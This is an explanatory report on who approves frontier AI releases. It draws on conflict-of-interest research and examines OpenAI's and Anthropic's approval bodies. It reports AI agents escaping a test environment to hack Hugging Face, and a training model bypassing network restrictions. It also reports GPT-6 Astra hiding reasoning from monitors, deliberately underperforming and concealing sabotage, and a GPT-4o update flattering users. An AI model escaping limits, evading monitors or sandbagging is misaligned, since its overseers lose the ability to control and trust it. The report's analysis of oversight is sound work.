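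Oddly, people paid by a competitor were more likely to support the drug. One explanation Lurie and colleagues offer is that people with financial ties may already have favoured the industry. If so, the panel leaned towards approval even though the payments didn't change anyone's vote. This matters for the remedy because making reviewers sell their shares removes an incentive without changing their attitude.

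*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a much larger study, found a different pattern in 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members with no ties (p = 0.03). Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ significantly from those with none. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high (p = 0.005).

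Odds ratios sound larger than the changes in probability they describe. If a member without ties has a 60% chance of supporting a drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 means a 69% chance for a member with ties, and 4.97 means 88%. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a press release on the study, adds that paid speakers and people with an ownership interest in the sponsor alone also tended to favor the sponsor. Because Pham-Kanter tested several kinds of tie, the direction of the result for advisory boards is more certain than its exact size. Her sample makes the results for sponsor ties more reliable than Lurie and colleagues' estimate from 11 meetings. But neither study assigned ties at random, so neither can show that money changed anyone's mind.

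These biases rarely changed a committee's recommendation. When Lurie and colleagues removed everyone with a tie from the count, the vote became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but the result never changed. They describe an exception outside their sample, a 2005 meeting on three painkillers of the same type as Vioxx. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market.

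*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports a more reassuring analysis by the law scholar James Cooper and a co-author. They reasoned that investors, who see nearly the same evidence as the committee, would be surprised if a biased panel approved a weak drug. Panels with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the approvals that surprised investors. Panels with and without conflicts also recommended approval at almost the same rate, 70.0% and 69.1%. However, investors may have known about the members' ties and expected a biased vote, in which case it would not have surprised them. Gaffney also points out that the analysis did not track which drugs later proved unsafe.

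There are two reasons to expect larger effects at an AI developer. First, the FDA has no product to sell and chooses its own advisers, so these studies measure the bias that remains after its screening. A developer that appoints its own advisory board is like a drug company choosing the panel that reviews its drug. Second, the share of members with ties may be much higher. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, the median share of people with a reported conflict at an FDA meeting was about 13%. In a field with few experts, many of whom have worked for or taken money from the same companies and donors, most of a panel could have ties.

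Pham-Kanter's figures give a rough idea of the difference. If five members vote independently and each has a 60% chance of supporting the product, a majority will favour it 68% of the time. If one member has a tie to the sponsor and to no other company, this rises to 71%, a change that would be hard to notice. If all five have such a tie, it rises to 82%, and if all five sit on the sponsor's advisory boards, it reaches 99%. The percentages come from drug reviewers and may not hold for AI reviewers, but the same arithmetic applies, so a bias that seldom matters on a mixed committee can decide the result when every member shares it.

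### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence about cause and effect. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

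The auditors faced strict rules on paper. They needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose and paid them. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

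In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

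Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The reform cut these false reports by 80%. Plants in the treatment group then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared the same auditor's reports across the two groups of plants. Auditors reported more truthfully when the plant could no longer hire or fire them, so the reform had not simply brought in more honest people.

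The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the effect came from no longer letting plants choose and pay their auditors, and how much came from the repeat visits and bonuses. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and without repeat visits, a plant could secretly pay for a good report. A developer that lets a neutral body choose its evaluator but has no check on the evaluator's accuracy would therefore copy only part of what worked.

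Accuracy is also harder to check in AI. An engineer can return to the same outlet pipe and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. There is no equally simple test of a claim that a model gives no serious help to an attacker, although a second team could repeat some experiments or insert a known fault to see whether the first team finds it. Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and more interest in the reformed scheme than it could use. The plants presumably cleaned up because their regulator could fine them or close them down, and did so fairly often. An honest report to a body without such powers might have changed the paperwork without reducing the pollution.

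The trial is still the best evidence here that how people are appointed and paid can distort their technical judgments, even when they are qualified and work under formal safeguards.

### Shopping for a favourable rating

Companies that sell bonds usually pay for the credit ratings that tell investors how risky the bonds are. A company can ask several agencies for a preliminary view, then pay for and publish the most favourable. This practice, called ratings shopping, can mislead investors even if every agency is honest.

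Suppose a developer privately consults three evaluators who work independently, and publishes only a favourable report. If each evaluator has a 30% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, at least one will approve it 66% of the time. If each has a 90% chance of approving a safe model, at least one will approve it 99.9% of the time. A favourable report is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to appear for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the developer had consulted a single evaluator and committed itself to publishing the answer, a favourable report would have been 3 times as likely for a safe model, even though the evaluator's work is equally good in both cases.

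An agency that knows issuers can go elsewhere may also rate them more generously to keep their business. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that fit this explanation. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades.

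Both studies make it credible that agencies adjust their opinions to suit clients, but neither measures the separate problem of clients hiding opinions they dislike. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required issuers to pay upfront, to address the agencies' incentive to please them. An agency that has already been paid has less to lose from an unwelcome rating, although it may still want the next contract.

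Shopping for a favorable assessment may be easier in AI than in credit. Investors often expect a bond to have a rating from a well-known agency and may notice if one is missing, but readers of a system card have no standard list of evaluators to check it against. A developer could remove much of the doubt by naming its evaluators before they begin and letting each publish whatever it finds, because readers could then tell if a report was missing.

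### Would excluding people with ties exclude the competent?

Barring everyone with a financial tie from voting is simple, but it can exclude people a committee needs, because companies often hire people who understand the subject. The missing cardiologist on the muraglitazar panel shows the kind of expertise a committee can lose. Pham-Kanter herself objects to counting ties without regard to their type. "We will lose some good along with the bad," she told Relias Media, a medical publisher. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* explains that the FDA has weighed the need for a member's services against the conflict when granting waivers.

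Lurie and colleagues are less worried about a shortage of experts. Seven of the 16 committees they studied kept the rate of disclosed conflicts at or below 20%. They take this as a sign that largely conflict-free panels are possible with enough effort. But medicine has many more specialists than AI safety, and a low rate of conflicts doesn't show that those seven committees gave better advice.

In a small field, the rule for excluding people can decide the vote. Suppose 14 of the 20 experts have ties to developers, and 7 of those 14 favour release, compared with 1 of the 6 without ties. If everyone with ties is excluded, any panel of five will have at least four opponents of release. This removes a bias if the ties caused the favourable opinions, but it removes the best-informed voters if the 14 are more favourable because they know how well the safeguards work. Nobody can tell from the vote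 which explanation is right. Asking both groups to predict the results of a test before anyone runs it would give some evidence, since people who understand the model better should predict better.

The definition of a financial tie matters just as much. A rule that counts consulting fees from a developer but ignores grants from a donor who wants AI development to slow down would tilt the panel towards refusal, and the opposite rule would tilt it towards approval. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter of advice to the FDA, treats "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from financial conflicts. A researcher who has spent ten years arguing that a danger is real, or that it is imaginary, has a reputation at stake regardless of funding.

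Instead of barring experts with close ties, a committee can let them present evidence and answer questions without giving them a vote. The committee keeps their knowledge but remains exposed to their influence. Lurie and colleagues found 47 instances of drug sponsors paying for members of the public to travel to FDA meetings and speak. These speakers had no vote, but they helped determine what the voters heard.

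Pham-Kanter's results suggest being strictest about voters whose only ties are to the company under review. That may work less well in AI, where someone paid by three rival developers might favour none of them but still share their interest in frequent releases. She studied votes on individual companies' drugs, so her results can't show whether people with ties across an industry are neutral about the industry.

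### The balance requirement in US law

American law treats the composition of the whole panel separately from the members' individual conflicts. The *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, as published by GSA, governs groups that advise the federal government. It requires legislation that sets up a committee to make the membership "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. The legislation must also protect the committee's "independent judgment" from inappropriate influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members.

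The act does not cover a company's own advisory board, but a company could adopt the same standard. Balance by function would mean, for instance, that a panel on biological and cyber risks includes people who understand both. Balance by viewpoint is harder to define. A five-person panel that matched the split among the 20 experts would have two supporters of release and three opponents. But the phrase "fairly balanced" doesn't specify whether an opinion held by only one expert in 20 should get a seat. A seat would make the opinion look four times as common as it is, but without one the panel would not represent it at all.

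Enforcement has been uncertain too. The National Academies note that the balance requirement clearly applies to committees created by Congress, but to those created by the executive branch only "to the extent they are applicable", a phrase the act does not define. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, one appeals judge thought courts could not enforce the requirement because the law left the matter to the agency's discretion, while another thought the law gave courts a standard they could apply.

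In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026), an article from an outlet sympathetic to him. He named the first replacements two days later. In March 2026 federal judge Brian Murphy suspended the new appointments and all the votes the new committee had taken.

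Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) describes why a judge paused the new committee. Of the 15 members then serving, only 6 appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, and at least 6 appeared to have none. Appointments had previously taken about two years, with applications, references and a detailed review. The judge concluded that the medical groups challenging the committee would probably succeed in showing that it was not fairly balanced. Retsef Levi, one of the new members, questioned how a judge could assess scientists' qualifications.

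The ruling is preliminary. At a hearing in October 2026, some appeals judges questioned whether Murphy had explained his authority to block the 13 appointees still at issue, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The administration did not appeal his suspension of the committee's votes. tdefender reported that later that month the appeal was still pending and the government was seeking new nominees.

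In an earlier ruling that let the lawsuit proceed, Murphy treated a panel's balance as a separate question from the motives for choosing its members. Even if Kennedy had not chosen members solely for their views, Murphy wrote, "it does not follow that the membership is fairly balanced", as quoted by the legal news site Law & Crime. The same test works for an AI developer's board. Outsiders can rarely prove why a company chose someone, but they can look up what each member had said about the company and its models before joining, and which relevant fields no member has worked in.

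## Who approves a model at OpenAI?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, gives the company's safety sign-offs. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of employees, first reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members are directors, oversees these decisions and can delay a release. OpenAI publishes a lot of evidence about its models but very little about how these people reach their decisions.

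### The route to a release

OpenAI's safety rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage) much easier. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

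Employees decide which scores on automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, then run the tests and send the results to SAG in a Capabilities Report. SAG either decides whether the model has reached the threshold or asks for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or tests by an outside evaluator.

If the model has crossed a threshold, employees write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent this, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence or recommends stronger protection. SAG is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

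The recommendation goes to what OpenAI calls its leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate. Leadership decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. It can reject SAG's advice or decide without SAG. OpenAI says this means SAG can't "filibuster". It also means SAG can't delay a launch by taking longer over a difficult case.

Leadership appoints SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and leadership can reappoint them, so the people SAG advises decide who stays in the group. The framework doesn't name the members or describe a voting procedure, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. A SAG recommendation may therefore be one person's conclusion after a discussion rather than the result of several separate votes.

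SAG still has some influence. It approves the descriptions of how each danger could arise, which determine what employees test for, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It can also ask independent experts to comment on the evidence. OpenAI promises to record SAG's decisions and reasons. Employees can request a summary, with some limits for sensitive information, so they could find out if leadership overruled SAG.

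For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results, its reasons for the decision and, for models above the High threshold, the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. It doesn't promise to publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or any disagreement within the group.

Approval can also depend on what competitors do, so the same evidence about a model could lead to different decisions. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the other release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

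The people who prepare the evidence changed in 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the research leaders for the three dangers all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Both accounts could describe the same reorganisation, but neither shows whether the reports SAG receives have become better or worse.

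OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes checks during research, internal use and public release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. SAG "may" take part, and the SSC oversees the process. By contrast, the 2025 framework requires SAG to review every deployment that the framework covers. The newer wording may simply reflect the larger number of reviews, but it leaves open whether a model can reach a new stage without SAG seeing the evidence.

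| Who | Who appoints them | Power over a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | OpenAI's leadership | Recommends | Leadership |
| Leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) | The company's board appoints the chief executive | Makes the final decision | The board can reverse a decision, and the SSC can delay a release |
| SSC | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, from its own members | Reviews decisions, demands information and can require safeguards or a delay | Unclear, because OpenAI has described some of its powers as shared with the full board |

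### How the SSC gained its powers

When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC in May 2024, six of its nine members worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. These were the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director, and five senior employees, including the heads of security and safety systems. The other three members were directors. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

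Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling much more capable AI, less than ten days before creating the committee. OpenAI also faced criticism that month over exit agreements that restricted what departing staff could say about it. A committee dominated by insiders was unlikely to reassure people who already doubted the company's management.

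In September 2024 OpenAI replaced this arrangement. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named a committee of four, without Altman or the senior employees. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Nakasone, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. "Along with the full board", the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with any concerns.

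OpenAI's descriptions of the Safety and Security Committee's power to delay a release vary. In February, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee had this authority, without mentioning the full board. The framework it published two months later lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, but gives the board the power to reverse a decision. If the committee needs the board's support to stop a model, a majority of the committee may not be enough.

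The committee became part of a settlement with California and Delaware in October 2025. OpenAI was reorganising its business as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would control it. The two states' attorneys general, who oversee charities, had been reviewing the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

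Under the agreements, safety decisions must come before financial considerations. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, although he may attend all the company's board meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, adds that the company must consider only its mission when making safety decisions, and that the SSC can require it to reduce risks.

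Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements may still matter, because OpenAI can rewrite its own framework but can't change an agreement with a state on its own. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", especially if the committee could hire staff. He also warned that the commitments might have little effect in practice.

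### An overlapping board and a silent chair

The SSC's members don't work for OpenAI's management, but they do have ties to the company. According to O'Brien, the three members other than Kolter also sat on OpenAI's board in late 2025, so people who oversee safety also help oversee the business. Bret Taylor chairs both the company's board and that of the Foundation, the charity the SSC's members serve. The Foundation owns a large stake in the company, so it becomes richer if the business does well.

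Some overlap between the SSC and the full board makes sense because directors know the company's plans and can replace managers who ignore the board, which a separate panel could not do. The requirement to consider only the mission is meant to address the conflict of interest. But a second vote by people who also sit on the committee adds little new evidence, and because management briefs both bodies, a misleading briefing could lead both to the same error.

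In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing AI models. Like Kolter, he can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. The Foundation said that in his government role he would withdraw from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

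Christiano's appointment gave the committee another technical expert who was willing to criticise the industry. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The Foundation announced his appointment six days after GPT-6 Astra's release, so the appointment doesn't show that he approved that model.

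The committee's record is harder to judge than its membership. In 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential, but he said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

The chair's silence isn't evidence that the committee had never acted, because a chair who always keeps proceedings confidential would give the same answer after no interventions or after ten. Even a committee that has never halted a release might have influence, because employees may fix problems before a meeting if they expect difficult questions. But outsiders can't distinguish such a committee from one that accepts whatever management brings it. OpenAI could publish the number of delays and required changes each year without revealing the details of any model.

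### Three disputed releases

Before the SSC existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed some releases. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

The public accounts of this dispute don't include the evidence on the features or whether anyone on the joint board voted against them. The incident was one of the grievances that led the directors to briefly remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI later announced that an outside law firm had investigated the removal and found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. That finding was about the directors' motives and didn't settle whether Altman's statement about the three features was accurate. The directors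 had relied on Altman's account of the joint board's decision, and they discovered the problem only because one of them asked for the record.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that it had released the update even though some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version.

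OpenAI admitted it had made the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions rather than measurements. It did not say who had made the decision or how many testers had objected. The objections turned out to be justified, but it is hard to know how much weight they deserved at the time without knowing how often testers feel uneasy about updates that cause no trouble.

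SAG's process was poorly suited to catching this problem because it reviews models for catastrophic risks, and a model can pass that review with a fault that ordinary users notice within hours. Flattery doesn't fall under any of the framework's three dangers, and the version published that same month had moved the related risk of persuasion to other company policies. Outside the framework, OpenAI later created an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it on how its products affect people.

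The third dispute was about the framework's wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its framework required and had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

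The framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before OpenAI uses a High cyber model widely inside the company. The requirement has no exception, but the risk description next to it refers to High cyber capability "in conjunction with" the ability to act for long periods without human direction. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and argued that only a model with both abilities needed the extra safeguards. It said that its tests had not shown the second ability in GPT-5.3-Codex and that it was complying with the law.

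The watchdog's reading is closer to the text of the requirement, but OpenAI's reading fits the explanation beside it. The public exchange didn't reveal who inside OpenAI had adopted the narrower reading or whether anyone had objected. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided whether it had complied, so an outside ruling would have been more useful than another statement from either side. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, but said it kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

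### Clearing GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models during experiments, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

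No court has yet ruled on these allegations. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem every major developer had identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. OpenAI had also concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Even if so, a careful decision about a public release can't prevent harm from a model that escapes during testing.

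Astra was not involved in the attack, but it was approved soon afterwards. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on its own tests and expert assessments.

By September 1 it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found ways to break out of a well-protected browser and take control of an operating system.

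OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient for release. In a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a simulation, based on the Hugging Face attack, that let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions.

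Some of the evidence OpenAI published on the day of the release was unfavourable. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's behaviour had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI said that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

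Publishing this finding counts in OpenAI's favour, but it also makes it more important to know who accepted the risk. Under the framework, leadership had to decide after hearing from SAG, unless it chose to proceed without SAG. Neither the September 1 announcement nor the release-day overview names a decision-maker, describes a SAG recommendation, mentions an SSC review or discloses a vote or dissent. SAG may have unanimously supported the release, or leadership may have overruled the group.

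It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Its 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

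OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back a large training run for future versions until August 28, when new safety requirements were in place. In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI said that safeguards for a Critical model must stop attackers from misusing it, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions it takes on its own. OpenAI published this standard together with its conclusion that Astra met it, so outsiders couldn't check whether the company had set the requirements before seeing the results.

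### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Saachi Jain said that the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits.

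CBS News does not mention any committee, vote or dissenting opinion behind the decision. Jain explained the decision publicly, but leadership had the final say under the framework. SAG or the SSC may have pressed for it, or management may have decided on its own before either had to object.

The refusal is good evidence that a model can fail OpenAI's tests and that the company will sometimes act on the result. Astra had passed on the same question, whether it stayed within authorised limits. Its approval is a little more informative because another model did not meet that standard, although an undiscovered flaw in the tests could have favoured both models.

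But circumstances had changed between the two decisions. A model in training bypassed network restrictions on September 20, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November account. Politicians and the press were also paying much closer attention to AI accidents. OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard to GPT-6.1 Astra than to its predecessor. Refusing GPT-6.1 Astra also cost the company less than withholding the predecessor would have, because it still had the predecessor to sell.

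The decision reveals much less about whether SAG or the SSC is independent. If the chief executive already wants to withhold a model with an obvious fault, a committee that always follows the chief executive will refuse to approve it, and one that makes up its own mind might refuse 95% of the time. A refusal is about equally likely from either committee, so it barely helps to tell them apart.

Now suppose the chief executive wants to release the model. The obedient committee might refuse 1% of the time, by accident or misunderstanding, and the independent one 20% of the time. A refusal would then favour independence by 20 to 1. The evidence would be even stronger if the chief executive pressed for the release and the company still didn't release the model, because that would show the committee had power as well as its own opinion.

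OpenAI's public accounts of the two Astra decisions describe no disagreement of this kind. The company already promises to record SAG's decisions and reasons, so it could publish how often leadership rejected a recommendation to delay and how often the SSC then intervened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to admit four outside organisations as embedded evaluators. These evaluators could check the figures if they had access to the records of the decisions as well as the models.

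## Who approves a model at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI?

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve the company's account of how dangerous its models are and decide how to respond. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, normally find out afterwards. Managers also decide at Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, though the rules these companies published in 2025 often left it unclear which managers.

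### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Anthropic addresses legal requirements, such as those in California's SB 53, in separate documents.

Anthropic's own specialists assess each danger and draft the risk report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

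Directors and trustees therefore see staff objections that a summary by management might omit, but only after the decision.

The policy doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The natural reading is that both have to approve, which would give the RSO a veto. How freely the RSO could use that veto would depend on who can dismiss the RSO, which the policy doesn't specify either.

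The RSO also carries out the policy, makes sure it has enough resources, checks major contracts against it, receives complaints about violations and makes judgment calls about what it means. The RSO is therefore partly approving the results of a programme that he or she runs. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company's share prospectus lists about 242 million shares for him, including some stock options, and a similar number for the chief executive, Dario Amodei. When a founder is RSO, both people who approve the report gain if the company does well, and this shared interest could sway both decisions.

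Anthropic's risk reports are also separate from its approvals of model releases. The company publishes a report every three to six months, covering all the models then available to the public and some that only staff use, and new models come out between reports. The RSO must approve relevant releases based on the company's risk assessments, but the detailed procedure of drafting, criticism and notification applies to the reports.

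Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only by staff, it has 30 days to publish after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research, and staff can keep using the model during that time. In its next risk report, Anthropic must review its own decision to use the model, discussing how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

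### When the board and the trustees have to agree

Anthropic's board and the LTBT must both approve a risk report if "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models are already dangerous, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, if tests show that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon and that its safeguards sometimes fail, Anthropic might argue that withholding the model would protect nobody because an attacker could get the same help from a competitor's.

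The argument can be correct, but every developer can make it at the same time. Each could point to the others, and all could release models that none would have defended on its own. Asking people with less to gain from a launch to approve the argument is a sensible check. This is the only case in which the policy lets the trustees block a decision directly.

The weakness is in deciding when the rule applies, because the policy doesn't define a "major role" and interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's duties. If the report claims that the safeguards are good enough and mentions competitors only in passing, the chief executive and the RSO can approve it on their own. Staff who read the draft may notice that it relies on the comparison with competitors more than it states. The directors and trustees will see their comments, but again only after the decision.

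In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to give more weight to what other developers do. In earlier versions, it had committed to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it still promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

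Anthropic (2026) said in April that it remains free to pause in other cases whenever it considers a pause appropriate. This leaves the decision to the people in charge, whereas the earlier policy tied it to a rule.

### When Anthropic has to bring in outsiders

Outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has also redacted it significantly.

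A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate before such help. In that case, automation must plausibly have caused much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

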